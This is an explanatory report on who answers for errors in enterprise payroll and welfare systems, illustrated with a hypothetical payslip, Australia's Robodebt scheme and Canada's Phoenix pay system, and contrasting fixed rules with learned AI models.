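# Accountability for automated errors when AI is built into enterprise software

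## Enterprise systems, embedded AI and the meaning of accountability

Enterprise systems are the large software packages that organisations use to run core functions such as payroll, accounting and casework. Most organisations buy this software from companies such as SAP, Oracle and Workday and keep it for a long time, so the incumbent vendor (the company that already supplies the system) may be one the customer chose decades ago. These vendors are now adding AI to products their customers already run. Embedded AI means AI functions that arrive this way rather than as a separate purchase.

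An error in an enterprise system can affect thousands of people's wages, benefits or criminal records before anyone with the power to stop it accepts that it is an error. Someone then has to explain what happened, which is difficult because several companies and departments usually contribute to a single output, even one as routine as a payslip.

### One payslip

A hypothetical hospital porter earns $20 an hour and works 42 hours one week. The last two hours are overtime at one and a half times the normal rate, so her gross pay should be $860.

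An employee enters her hours and her manager approves them. They control this step, but the software they use may not come from the payroll vendor. SAP's *Payroll and Post Payroll Processing* (2023), a test script for customers of its cloud payroll product, covers the case where hourly workers' hours come from another company's time system, but it excludes the connection to that system from the test. The customer has to make sure the connection works.

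Next, the software turns hours into categories of pay. North Carolina runs its state payroll on SAP software. *FN-10 Time, Payroll, Accounting Integration Summary*, from the state's Office of the State Controller, explains to staff how the software uses federal and state rules and the employee's classification to sort hours into "wage types" such as regular wages, overtime or holiday premium. The software assigns forty of the porter's hours to one wage type and two to another. Lawmakers and union negotiators write the rules, the employer decides what they mean in unclear cases, and somebody has to enter that interpretation as settings in the vendor's product.

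SAP's *The Payroll Process*, an older guide, describes how payroll staff then run the calculation. They first release a group of employees for payroll, which freezes any data that could affect present or past pay. The program calculates each person's pay and rejects the records it cannot process. These rejected records are exceptions, which are cases that software flags for a person because they fail a check. Staff correct the data, rerun payroll for the corrected employees and do a trial posting to the accounts, which can reveal further faults, such as a cost centre deleted in the meantime.

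These checks are good at finding missing or inconsistent data, but they would probably not find a wrong overtime rate. If someone had set the overtime label to pay $20 an hour instead of $30, the porter's pay would come out at $840 and the run could finish without an error message. SAP provides a report for spot checks on individual results, but a person has to pick the right employee and know what the result should be.

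Once payroll staff close the run, the porter can view her payslip, and the staff create the payment file for the bank. In SAP's 2023 sequence, viewing the payslip is the employee's only task between the start of the run and the creation of the bank file, although she knows best how long she worked.

In the last step, the software posts the amounts to the ledger, the organisation's books of account, using a mapping from wage types to accounts that finance staff control. A single code can change the account. In North Carolina, when a temporary worker fills a permanent post, the worker's own code overrides the post's code and the salary goes to a different account. If anyone later corrects the porter's overtime, the software recalculates the old week, reverses the old posting and enters the new one in the current period, because finance staff have usually closed the books for the earlier period.

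### The parties behind it, and why their systems last

The vendor wrote the calculation program. An integrator, a firm that customers pay to configure, customise and install a vendor's software, often entered the settings. The hospital is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system on its own staff, customers or citizens. It supplied the data and approved the rules.

Canada's federal payroll shows how many organisations can be involved in a single automated payment. The government chose PeopleSoft, a commercial pay product, and hired IBM to customise and install it. Public Services and Procurement Canada runs the resulting system, which it named Phoenix. *Phoenix Pay Problems* (2017), a report by the Office of the Auditor General of Canada, traced a pay change for the 46 departments and agencies that used a central pay office. The department entered data in its own personnel system,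 a pay advisor in the central office entered more data into Phoenix, Phoenix calculated the pay, and the department reviewed the amount and authorised payment. These departments had no direct access to Phoenix, even though they authorised the payments it calculated.

Vendors design software packages for typical customers, and few customers match the design. For its Phoenix pay system, the Canadian government had to fit in more than 80,000 pay rules, arising from over 105 collective agreements and other contracts, and connect 34 personnel systems. It added more than 200 custom-built programs. A customer can learn little about such code from the vendor's tests of its standard product. A study that the government commissioned after the launch recommended simplifying the rules first. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Modernizing the Pay System* (2026) found the same pattern in the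 project to replace Phoenix with a product called Dayforce. It reported that officials had made slow progress in agreeing simpler rules with the unions, and so had ordered three custom applications at a cost of almost $4 million a year. It would be unfair to blame carelessness alone, because many pay rules are terms of collective agreements, which a software project cannot cancel.

Customisation is also one reason these systems last, since a replacement has to reproduce everything people have added. Phoenix's predecessor ran for 40 years, and the preliminary estimate for Dayforce is over $4.2 billion, excluding some of the departments' own moving costs. The US government also keeps systems for decades. GAO's *Information Technology* (2025), a review by the audit office of the US Congress, lists the 11 federal systems most in need of modernisation, which are 23 to 60 years old. Two of them,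 at the Treasury, run on programming languages that fewer and fewer people can maintain. Private firms are also slow to replace their systems. When DSAG (2026), the association of German-speaking SAP customers, surveyed 198 member organisations, 54 per cent still used SAP's older generation of software, down from 68 per cent two years earlier. DSAG's chairman attributed the delays to complexity, scarce skills and limited budgets.

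Over such a span, the system's data become the official version of the facts, and the system becomes what the trade calls a system of record. This happens partly because reusing the data is convenient. The ledger, the tax return and the pension file all take their figures from the payroll results, so a porter who disputes her payslip with a diary of her hours seems to be arguing against four records, though three are copies of the first. Unfamiliarity with the technology also contributes. Margetts (2021), in *The good, the bad and the scapegoat*, argues that British officials outsourced their systems, stopped understanding them, and came to treat them as "definitive sources of information and truth". Her argument rests on long study of the field rather than measurement, but later figures are consistent with it. In the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *State of digital government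 review* (2025), only 28 per cent of survey respondents thought their organisation had the internal capability to monitor and drive its suppliers' performance.

### Fixed rules and learned models

The porter's pay came from fixed rules. Somebody wrote the rule that hours above 40 earn one and a half times the rate, and anyone with access can find and read it. In *Why AI Needs a System of Record (and Vice Versa)*, Colwell, a strategist at the software vendor Workday, makes the usual contrast that conventional software is deterministic, so the same input always produces the same output, while AI is probabilistic. This is true of a single rule but rather too simple for a whole system. The inputs to a large system include the order and timing of messages between its parts, so a fault can appear once and never recur when an engineer tries to reproduce it.

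Developers build a learned model by supplying many examples rather than writing the rule themselves. A training procedure then adjusts the numbers inside the model until its outputs fit those examples well. Suppose the porter writes "stayed on for handover" beside her last two hours, and a model must classify them as overtime or not. It might compute a probability of 0.8 that they are overtime, because similar notes in the training examples were mostly labelled that way. If the answer is wrong, the developers can't trace it to a faulty line of code. They can measure how often the model errs over many cases, but that doesn't explain this particular error.

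A language model, the kind of learned model behind chatbots, computes a probability for each possible next word or word fragment. The surrounding program usually picks one at random according to those probabilities, and the process repeats, so two identical requests can get different answers. By contrast, a learned model that scores files for risk will normally give the same file the same score until somebody retrains it, though the score is still only a statistical estimate.

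Embedded AI puts both kinds of software into one process. Colwell recommends running AI agents (AI systems that carry out a task in several steps and can change records or trigger actions) inside the system of record, where the customer's permissions and approval steps already apply. Workday sells such systems, so the advice suits its interests, but permissions do limit what an agent can touch. They do not make its output correct. If a model labels the porter's two hours wrongly, the fixed rules will calculate correctly from the wrong label, and the payslip will look normal. Frimpong (2026), in *AI Debris*, argues that organisations often write AI classifications and risk scores back into their databases as if they were accurate, and that these records outlast the model. The argument is conceptual, with two illustrative cases, and Frimpong does not estimate how often this happens.

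The mixing of AI and enterprise software has barely begun in SAP's market. Among respondents to DSAG's survey who had implemented AI, 3 per cent had it in production with SAP's tools, compared with 77 per cent with other companies' tools. Older systems may also get AI, since Forrester's *SAP Sapphire 2026*, an analyst firm's commentary, reports that SAP is extending some assistants and agents to older installations whose owners have committed to moving to the cloud.

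Much of what the public knows about automated errors comes from five scandals, most of which had nothing to do with learned models:

- Horizon, the British Post Office's branch accounting system, registered cash shortfalls that were not real, and hundreds of people were convicted of crimes such as theft and false accounting.
- Robodebt, an Australian welfare programme, raised unlawful debts by spreading people's annual income evenly over fortnights.
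- Phoenix left Canadian public servants underpaid, overpaid or not paid at all.
- In the Dutch childcare benefits affair, the tax administration wrongly accused about 26,000 families of fraud.
- In Michigan, the state's unemployment insurance system produced tens of thousands of false findings of fraud.

Only the Dutch case involved a learned model, which Frimpong describes as a "self-learning" algorithm for classifying risk. Even there, the model selected applications for scrutiny, and officials decided what to demand from the families. Horizon and Phoenix were conventional software, and the Robodebt debts and Michigan's automatic fraud findings came from fixed rules. The five cases are therefore good evidence about how organisations treat automated output but weak evidence about learned models. Applying their lessons to learned models requires separate support.

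### What accountability means

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. All of these elements must be present, so a company that publishes a report on its own failure is not accountable in this sense if nobody can question the report or act on it. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* divides the relationship into much the same steps and allows for good consequences as well as bad. Establishing whether accountability exists in a given case therefore means asking who answers to whom, for what, and with what consequences.

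In everyday speech, people confuse accountability with causal responsibility (whose act or product brought the error about), moral blame (who behaved badly) and liability (a legal duty to compensate for harm or accept a penalty). In the case of the porter's payslip, all four could fall on different parties. Suppose a routine update from the vendor reset the hospital's overtime rate to $20. The vendor had plainly warned customers to check that setting. The payroll manager read the warning, ignored it, and then closed the porters' complaints without looking at them. A new finance director arrived shortly afterwards.

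The vendor's update caused the underpayment, and the payroll manager deserves the blame. The hospital, as the employer, is liable for the missing wages. The finance director is accountable, meaning that she has to explain the failure to the hospital's board, which can question and dismiss her, although she neither caused it nor did anything wrong.

Loi and Spielkamp (2021), in *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations*, count responsibility as one element of accountability, alongside answerability and exposure to sanctions. This makes sense, because it seems unjust to punish someone who was not responsible. For errors in enterprise systems, though, a narrower definition that leaves out responsibility has the practical advantage of letting a forum demand an explanation before anyone has established the cause, which may take years.

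Loi and Spielkamp better explain how the relationship breaks down. They imagine a personnel officer who relies on software that rates job applicants. She was poorly trained and is short of time, and her managers encourage her to use the tool for everything. If someone asks for her reasons, she gives them truthfully, but they are bad reasons because she does not know that the software is unsuited to the case. The person she turned down may be entitled to an explanation from her department, but not from her boss or the developer, whose choices mattered at least as much. This can happen even when the model is not opaque, and Loi and Spielkamp point out that many systems without AI raise the same difficulty.

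In both 2017 and 2026, auditors examining Canada's government pay system wrote that all departments and agencies "have a shared accountability" for paying employees accurately and on time. The auditors also listed each body's tasks in some detail. But an employee with a wrong paycheque needs to know which body has to answer for the error and what happens to that body if its answer is poor, and "shared accountability" doesn't specify either.

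## What counts as an automated error

An employee who wants someone to answer for a wrong paycheque first has to show that it is wrong. This can be hard because people use the word "error" in two ways. A software engineer usually means that a program didn't follow its specification, while the employee means that she wasn't paid what she was owed. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, the software worked as designed for more than four years, yet hundreds of thousands of people received debt demands that had no legal basis.

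### One wrong payslip, four causes

The hospital porter should get $860 for her 42 hours, but her payslip shows $840 because the system paid the last two hours at the ordinary rate. At least four different faults could produce that figure.

A defect is a fault that makes software depart from its specification. For example, the hospital's specification might require time and a half for hours above 40, while the program pays them at the ordinary rate. A tester can find this defect by calculating the pay from the specification, which gives $860, and comparing it with the program's output.

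Suppose instead that the payroll department misread the union agreement and wrote into the specification that handover time earns the ordinary rate. The software then applies a wrong rule exactly as specified, which is a rule error. The same tester would miss it because she takes her expected result from the specification, so both figures are $840 and both are wrong. More test cases wouldn't help, since their expected results would come from the same specification. Somebody has to compare the specification with the agreement, or with the law if the rule comes from a statute, and a software tester may not be the right person to do it.

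The program and the rule could also both be right while the personnel file is wrong. The file might, for example, list the porter in a grade that earns no overtime. Recalculating her pay from the file would give $840 again, so when the input data may be wrong, it is more useful to compare the file with something outside the system, such as her contract.

Finally, the learned model that reads the porter's notes might wrongly label "stayed on for handover" as ordinary time. That label looks as plausible as a correct one. No specification defines the right label for this note, so a reviewer has to find out what happened on the ward. Reviewers also learn little about the model from a single case. Suppose it labels 10,000 notes, and reviewers check a random 500 against the rosters and find 15 wrong, or 3 per cent. With the usual margin of error for a sample of this size, they can estimate that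 between about 150 and 450 of the 10,000 labels are wrong, but they can identify only the 15 they found.

*Risk Architecture for AI-Native Engineering Teams* (Iyer, 2026) describes the same change in testing, from a pass or fail on each case to confidence bounds over a range of inputs. Its examples of false output include an Air Canada chatbot that invented a refund policy. The error could be detected only by comparing the chatbot's answer with the airline's real policy.

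Andrews (2022), in *A Trust Framework for Government Use of Artificial Intelligence and Automated Decision Making*, argues that government systems whose decisions affect a person should run on fixed rules, or that officials should at least test their outputs against such rules. Fixed rules help only if they are lawful, so Andrews also wants officials to be able to trace each output to its legal authority. Robodebt ran on fixed rules but would have failed this second requirement.

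### How Robodebt produced a debt

Australian welfare recipients had to report their earnings every fortnight, and from July 2010 the law applied its income tests fortnight by fortnight. Someone with irregular work could be entitled to a full benefit one fortnight and much less the next.

The Department of Human Services, which paid benefits through Centrelink, introduced Robodebt in July 2015 to recover money from people who had under-reported their earnings. Justice Murphy described the steps in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the Federal Court of Australia judgment that approved the first settlement of a class action over the scheme. The system took a person's income from tax office records, spread it evenly over the fortnights under review, and compared the result with what the person had reported for each fortnight. If the averaged figures implied an overpayment,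 the system automatically sent a letter asking the person to confirm or update their income. If the person didn't reply in time, or didn't explain the difference well enough, the system treated the averaged figures as true, calculated a debt and sent a demand.

For example, a kitchen hand might earn A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights, then lose her job and spend the next 13 on benefit with no earnings, which she reports correctly. Her tax record shows A$26,000 for the year, and averaging assigns A$1,000 to every fortnight. In a simplified version of the real income tests, a recipient can earn A$100 a fortnight without losing any benefit, and each further dollar reduces the benefit by 50 cents.

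| | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights on benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings per fortnight | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Earnings after averaging | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Apparent overpayment per fortnight | none, as she received no benefit | (1,000 − 100) × 0.5 = A$450 |

The false debt comes to A$5,850 over 13 fortnights. The tax record and her own reports are both accurate, and the arithmetic is right. The averaged fortnights add up to A$26,000, so a check on the yearly total would also pass.

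A second person might earn A$1,000 in every fortnight of the year, claim benefit for the same 13 fortnights and report no earnings. He really would owe A$5,850. His tax record would be identical to the kitchen hand's, so no calculation on that record alone could tell the two apart. Averaging can also miss real overpayments. If the kitchen hand had drawn benefit while she was working and declared only half her wages, the averaged A$1,000 would have matched her false reports.

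Averaging is accurate for people with steady earnings, but many welfare recipients' earnings vary. Peter Whiteford, a public policy professor who wrote a report for the later inquiry into the scheme, pointed out in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that averaging works especially badly for students because the academic and tax years don't coincide.

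The letters were supposed to deal with this problem by letting people correct the figures. In effect, they moved the burden of proof from the department to the recipient, who now had to show that she hadn't been overpaid. The reviews went back as far as the 2010–11 tax year, and Justice Murphy noted that people often found it very hard to produce old payslips, bank statements and letters from former employers. This would be particularly awkward for the kitchen hand, because nobody issues a payslip for a fortnight without work. She would need the payslips from her old job to show that all her earnings fell in the other half of the year.

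If someone didn't pay, the government could take the money from their tax refund or bank account and could add a penalty. The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them.

### The legal advice and the Amato case

Government lawyers compared the rule with the law before Cabinet approved the scheme. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by former judge Catherine Holmes, reconstructed what happened. Justice Beach quoted long passages of its report in the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026).

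In late 2014, Human Services described its idea to the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy. The department's in-house lawyers replied that the law used a person's actual fortnightly earnings, so averaging might be inconsistent with it. The department's separate policy advice was firmer and warned that debts calculated this way might be wrong. Both pieces of advice required only reading a description of the proposed rule, not running or inspecting a program.

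In February 2015, a briefing paper told ministers that the plan would need a change in the law. But by early March, the proposal for Cabinet said that no legislation was necessary and that the new approach would not change how officials assessed income. It did not mention averaging. A Cabinet committee approved the proposal on 25 March, as part of a package that the government expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

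The scheme then continued despite about 29 tribunal decisions against averaging and an ombudsman's investigation. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, a senior government lawyer, advised that aspects of averaging did not comply with social security law. Two months later the government conceded a test case, *Amato v Commonwealth*. It agreed to a declaration that the debt was invalid because the information before the decision-maker could not establish that the person owed that amount, which is the same problem as with the two identical tax records.

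A further declaration in 2021 clarified that a debt decision was invalid if it relied solely on averaged tax data, without evidence that the person was likely to have earned a constant amount. Averaging was therefore not unlawful in itself, and officials could have used a mismatch as a reason to investigate. Neither case was decided after a contested trial, because the government conceded Amato and settled the class action on the first day of trial. But the government admitted in its formal defence that averaging alone could not establish a debt, so there is little doubt about the rule.

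In its July 2023 report, the Royal Commission called the Robodebt scheme "neither fair nor legal", in a passage that Prime Minister Albanese quoted in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. The Commission found that Scott Morrison, the social services minister in 2015 and later prime minister, had allowed Cabinet to be misled because he did not ask why the legal warning had disappeared. Holmes's preface, in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), also describes "dishonesty and collusion" to hide the scheme's lack of legal foundation.

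Several of the 57 recommendations of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme would require comparing a system's rules with the law, which an ordinary software test does not do. The commission recommended that every new policy proposal state whether it needs a change in the law to be lawful, and that any legal advice on that question accompany the proposal to Cabinet ministers. It also recommended that departments make the business rules and algorithms behind automated decisions available to independent experts.

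### Refunds, settlements and sanctions

In 2020 the government promised to refund everything it had collected on debts based on averaged income and to cut the unpaid ones to zero. The first class action settlement added A$112 million in 2021, largely in place of interest on the money the government had held. About 202,000 of the 648,000 people in the class received nothing from the settlement, mainly because officials had calculated their final debts from payslips, bank statements and other evidence they had supplied.

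The case was then reopened because the Royal Commission's documents supported a new claim of misfeasance in public office, which requires that officials knew their conduct was unlawful or were recklessly indifferent to whether it was. The government agreed to pay up to A$548.5 million more, including A$475 million for compensation, with the rest covering legal costs and administration. Justice Beach approved the settlement on 23 June 2026.

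People who had money taken from them can choose a fixed A$1,750. Those who paid nothing, or who turned out to owe at least as much as the government took, can get A$1,000 if they show that the debt caused them a loss. Anyone in these groups can instead ask for an individual assessment, which may lead to a considerably larger payment but requires evidence and takes longer. The settlement also covers people who developed a psychiatric illness after the death of someone close to them, if a Robodebt demand contributed materially to the death. The fixed payments should be complete by February 2027 and the individual ones by the end of July 2028, according to the estimates before the court.

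About 125,000 people have registered, and the total cost to the government exceeds A$2.4 billion (SBS News, *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved*, 2026). In September 2026 Parliament passed a bill (OPAX, *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026*, 2026) to exempt the payments from tax and from the income tests for benefits (AAP News, *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*). The court allowed the firm that financed the reopened litigation A$35 million, and the firm is appealing (Caulfield, *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout*, 2026).

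Sanctions on individuals have been harder to secure. The Royal Commission referred six people to Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission, whose report, *Operation Myrtleford* (March 2026), found serious corrupt conduct by two of them. Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled Social Services officers in 2015 while they were preparing the Cabinet proposal. Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, had intentionally misled the ombudsman in 2017. The agency cleared the other four, including Morrison, of corrupt conduct. It referred nobody for prosecution, because key admissions from its investigation are not admissible in a criminal trial and the remaining evidence was too weak.

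### Policy failure or technology failure?

Anton van den Hengel, an AI researcher, argues that the technology was not at fault. In an email quoted in the University of Adelaide's *A failure of artificial intelligence* (2021), he wrote that it "did what it was asked very effectively", but that the request was "daft". When the Royal Commission reported, he stressed in a statement carried by Medianet (2023) that the scheme used no AI, and said that automation magnifies the impact of human decisions but that they are still human decisions.

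A thought experiment supports him. If the department had hired thousands of clerks to average incomes by hand, the resulting demands would have been just as unlawful. A software patch could not have fixed the problem, because the program had no relevant defect.

By contrast, Murray, Cheong and Paterson (2023), in *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt*, treat the scheme as a warning about automated decision-making. The thought experiment is also less realistic than it looks, because the clerks would have been expensive. Clarke, Michael and Abbas describe lower labour costs as one of the scheme's main purposes, and Whiteford notes that it reduced human investigation of mismatches. An official who rang the kitchen hand's old employer could have learned within minutes that she had left halfway through the year. The software had no such step and turned an unanswered letter into a debt.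 The department introduced the automation and the rule together, so it is hard to say how much of the harm came from each.

Van den Hengel is right about the source of the fault, but people looking for such faults still need to examine the software, because the policy in the program was the one that affected the public, whatever the official documents described. The calculation rules showed that the scheme relied on averaging, which readers could not have learned from the Cabinet proposal.

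His argument also shows why the engineer's definition of "error", a departure from the specification, is too narrow. Under that definition, the averaged debts were not errors, and a department could truthfully tell the kitchen hand that its system was working correctly. It is more useful to call an output an automated error when the facts or the law do not support it, whether or not the software worked as specified.

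Under this definition, a bad policy is not necessarily an error. If Parliament had lawfully cut benefits by half, the lower payments would have been harsh but correct. The definition does cover some demands for money that people owed. In the class action, the government argued that some people had been overpaid even though averaging could not prove it, and later calculations from payslips confirmed a debt for some of them. The original demands were still errors because nothing the department knew at the time justified them.

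An error also need not be an accident. Whiteford called Robodebt a "policy fiasco" that differed from others in being intentional. Justice Murphy, judging on the evidence available in 2021, leaned towards a "stuff-up" over a conspiracy. Five years later, with the Royal Commission's documents before him, Justice Beach thought the case for misfeasance was stronger for the period after 2017, when the problems were well known, but he never had to decide it because of the settlement. All three were judging what officials knew and intended, and the kitchen hand's debt is false whichever of them is right.

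Iyer uses Robodebt as a warning about learned models, while acknowledging that it did not involve one. In Iyer's account, the failure happened where one process produced an estimate and the next treated it as a fact, just as payroll rules would accept a model's wrong label as fact. The parallel is reasonable, but Iyer bases the risk on a model of how teams work, not on observations of real teams.

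The comparison is also limited because a learned model's errors are harder to trace. Once the government accepted that averaging was unlawful, it could look for every debt that depended on averaging and write to the people concerned. A department that found its model wrong in 3 per cent of cases would not know which ones, and would have to recheck the cases one by one.

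## How one error spreads through payroll

Robodebt produced false debts by applying the same wrong rule to hundreds of thousands of people. Payroll errors can also multiply within one person's records through propagation, in which an error in one record or calculation causes errors in others. If the hospital's personnel file lists the porter in a grade that earns no overtime, that mistake can later cause a wrong pension contribution and a wrong tax slip.

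The wrong grade can spread in four ways. The personnel system sends it to linked systems, such as payroll and pensions. Later calculations, such as a backdated pay rise, start from the wrong amount. When the porter complains, somebody has to correct her pay by hand, which can introduce new mistakes and delays other people's corrections, creating a backlog. If the hospital replaces its software before anyone fixes her file, it will copy the wrong grade into the new system.

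Canada's federal payroll has had all of these problems since the government launched Phoenix in 2016, and officials are now trying to keep the old errors out of its replacement.

### How Canada launched Phoenix

In 2009 the government started two projects together, one to replace its old pay system and one to move the pay work of 46 departments and agencies to a single centre in Miramichi, New Brunswick. IBM won the software contract in 2011, and the centre was running by 2012.

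The Auditor General found in 2018 that the project's executives had removed functions, cut back testing and cancelled a pilot to stay within their budget and timetable, and called the project an "incomprehensible failure" of management and oversight. *Root Cause Analysis on Phoenix Issues*, a 2017 government study by the Interdepartmental Analysis Working Group, describes one gap. The designers had assumed that departments would enter pay changes by the time the changes took effect. Near the end of the project, they added a program for late entries, but to meet the launch date they left out late extensions of temporary appointments, so pay advisers had to process those by hand.

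IBM advised the government in May 2015 to delay the launch because of critical problems. The government still launched Phoenix in 34 departments and agencies in February 2016 and in another 67 that April.

The government had meanwhile eliminated about 1,200 pay positions in departments and created 550 in Miramichi. According to the Office of the Auditor General of Canada, the government expected the centre's 460 pay advisers to do the work of the previous 1,200. But the errors created more work. By the end of June 2017, outstanding pay errors totalled more than C$520 million, counting both overpayments and underpayments. The centre has since grown to more than 1,800 people processing pay, according to Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Integrated strategy for human resources and pay* (2025), although it serves only three more departments than at its launch.

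### One late acting appointment

Canadian public servants who temporarily fill a higher-level job get "acting" pay. Managers often report these appointments late, and the working group traced how Phoenix handled them in 2017.

Suppose a clerk who normally earns C$2,500 a fortnight fills in for her supervisor at C$2,800 for two fortnights, and her manager reports it only afterwards. She has already received C$5,000 and should have received C$5,600. The old system would have paid her the C$600 difference. Phoenix kept a separate record for each job, so it first treated the whole C$5,000 as an overpayment. In the next pay period it paid her C$5,600 for the acting job and took back the C$5,000. If both steps worked, she ended up with the C$600 she was owed.

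A finance officer had to authorise the payment. An officer who saw C$5,600 for one clerk, but not the matching deduction, might reject the payment. The deduction could still go ahead, leaving the clerk with little or no pay.

The officer might instead hold the payment for a closer look, which could cause a tax error. Phoenix taxed a held payment as if the employee received that amount every fortnight. The clerk would therefore be taxed at the rate for someone earning C$145,600 a year, when even her acting salary is only C$72,800. She could reclaim the excess in her tax return, but she would be short of money until then.

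Old data could also cause a tax error. If the personnel system listed the acting job in another province, Phoenix refunded tax under one province's rules and deducted it under the other's. Some of these locations were wrong because departments had "borrowed" position numbers from other offices over the years.

If the appointment continued into the new year, a defect in how the underlying PeopleSoft software calculated pensions made the clerk contribute too much. The government had no way to refund the excess, and the working group did not know how many people had lost money.

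A pay adviser might not notice any of this. The log for late appointments recorded whether the program had processed a case, but not the net payment, so a case could appear as a success when the employee's pay was zero. Another query showed the net payment, but many advisers could not access it. The working group warned that such problems would recur every pay period until the employee complained.

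The links between systems added to the problem. To start and end one acting appointment, the personnel system had to send Phoenix four entries, which switched one job record on and the other off and then reversed the change. The connecting software could process these entries in any order. If they arrived out of order, Phoenix could pay the employee for both jobs or for neither.

Phoenix then passed its results to the pension system and to more than 100 outside organisations, including tax authorities, unions and insurers. When employees complained that their tax slips for 2016 were wrong, the working group found no fault in the program that produced them. The program had correctly added up the earnings recorded in Phoenix, but those earnings included errors that nobody had yet corrected.

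### Workarounds and the backlog

Staff at the pay centre found ways around some of these faults. Employees in remote places receive an allowance that can be as large as their regular pay. When someone entered an acting appointment late, while it was still running, Phoenix took back the allowance, and an adviser had to restart it by hand. If the appointment had already ended, Phoenix failed to take the allowance back. So the centre had departments wait until short appointments ended before entering them.

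This workaround protected the allowance, but it required making entries late in a system that handled late entries badly. It also relied on what was probably a second fault. An engineer who fixed that fault without knowing about the workaround would have stopped people's allowances again.

Manual corrections take time, and delays cause more errors. If a department reports a resignation late, for example, the former employee keeps getting paid. The working group found that slow processing was creating new overpayments, while the shortage of staff delayed their recovery. Even after the early crisis, late entry or processing still accounts for about 70 per cent of overpayments, according to Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Standing Committee on Public Accounts* (2026), a briefing for a parliamentary hearing. Officials also could not track underpayments accurately until they had processed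 the backlog, as the Government of Canada acknowledged in *Pay system* (2020), an earlier parliamentary briefing.

In its March 2026 audit, the Office of the Auditor General of Canada counted 233,653 transactions that were overdue as of 30 September 2025, affecting more than 133,000 employees. About 66 per cent were over a year old and 7 per cent were over six years old. The department had planned to clear everything older than a year by March 2026. The auditors also criticised the department for measuring processing time as only the time advisers spend on a case, which leaves out the time employees wait for documents from other departments.

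The department's own figures have improved since then:

| Date | All open transactions | Over a year old |
|---|---|---|
| 23 April 2025 | 327,000 | 161,000 |
| 24 September 2025 | 287,000 | 136,000 |
| 25 March 2026 | 206,000 | 92,000 |
| 6 May 2026 | 214,000 | 88,000 |

The May figures come from the hearing transcript, the House of Commons Standing Committee on Public Accounts' *Evidence* (2026). Arianne Reza, the department's deputy minister, compared the 88,000 old cases with the auditors' September figure of about 155,000, a fall of 43 per cent. The fall is 35 per cent if measured from the department's own September count of 136,000. Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Public Service Pay Centre dashboard* (2025) reports that the department stopped including some transactions in April 2025. That may be why the two September counts differ, though it is unclear whether it accounts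 for the whole gap.

A 35 per cent reduction in about seven months is real progress, but it takes an enormous amount of work. Over the 12 reporting periods to March 2026, the centre received about 1.37 million transactions and processed about 1.49 million, so only about one in thirteen processed transactions reduced the backlog. A wave of job cuts or a new collective agreement could easily add enough transactions to erase that margin. In March 2026, officials hoped to have fewer than 70,000 old cases by the summer. By May, the target was 76,000 by July and zero by March 2027.

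### Is federal pay 98.8 per cent accurate?

At a staff briefing on 5 March 2026, Alex Benay, the associate deputy minister in charge of pay, said that the latest pay run was 98.8 per cent accurate. He did not explain what the figure measured, according to the transcript in Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Integrated strategy for human resources and pay* (2026). If he meant people, about 5,160 of about 430,000 would have received the wrong pay in that run. If he meant paycheques, the same rate would mean about 154,000 wrong ones a year, since Phoenix produces about 12.8 million.

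Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Supporting Documentation* defines accuracy for a similar indicator, the percentage of pay transactions that are accurate and on time. There, "accurate" refers to the gross-to-net calculation, which subtracts tax and other deductions from gross pay. It isn't clear whether Benay's figure uses this definition. If it does, it misses many of the errors that matter most to employees. Suppose nobody has recorded in Phoenix that the clerk is acting for her supervisor. Phoenix will calculate her deductions correctly, but on gross pay of C$2,500 instead of C$2,800, and her pay will still count as accurate.

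The auditors found that 29 per cent of employees had an error in their basic or acting pay at some point in 2024–25. In the transactions they tested, about two-thirds of the errors came from data entry and the rest from delays. The 29 per cent figure can be consistent with the department's account, because a small error rate in each pay run can affect many people over a year. If errors affected a random 1.2 per cent of employees in each of 26 pay runs, about 27 per cent would have at least one during the year (1 − 0.988²⁶ ≈ 0.27). In practice, an uncorrected error tends to recur every payday, so the same rate would affect fewer people for longer.

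Both figures could therefore be right, but the department's is much less useful to someone waiting for a correction. The 133,000 employees with overdue transactions were equal to about half the number of people the pay centre serves. At the May hearing, an opposition member said that, according to the department's plan, 80,000 employees had potential pay errors at the centre. Without a published definition, nobody outside the department can tell how many of these people it counts as correctly paid in its 98.8 per cent figure.

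### Moving to Dayforce

Some of Phoenix's problems came from older systems. The working group found that gaps in the job histories that officials had transferred to Phoenix contributed to mismatches between personnel and pay records. Reza told the committee that many Phoenix problems came from inconsistent start dates across the government's personnel systems, which store dates in different formats.

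The auditors warned that any transactions still in the backlog when Dayforce replaces Phoenix could carry existing errors into the new system. Dayforce is to replace Phoenix and about 30 personnel systems at a preliminary cost of more than C$4.2 billion. The government has already spent nearly C$5 billion dealing with Phoenix's failures since 2017, according to a union report that the Global Payroll Association summarised in *Report into Phoenix payroll disaster ten years on* (2026).

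The department plans to start with three organisations and to clear their backlogs first. Between April and September 2025, it cut the backlog by 61 per cent at Shared Services Canada, the government's IT agency, and by 44 per cent for its own staff, but by only 21 per cent elsewhere. The auditors found that it had not fully assessed whether this approach would leave later departments with more and older cases. The department has also brought the final changeover forward by three years, to March 2031, which leaves less time to clean up the data. It did so partly to avoid the cost of running two systems for so long.

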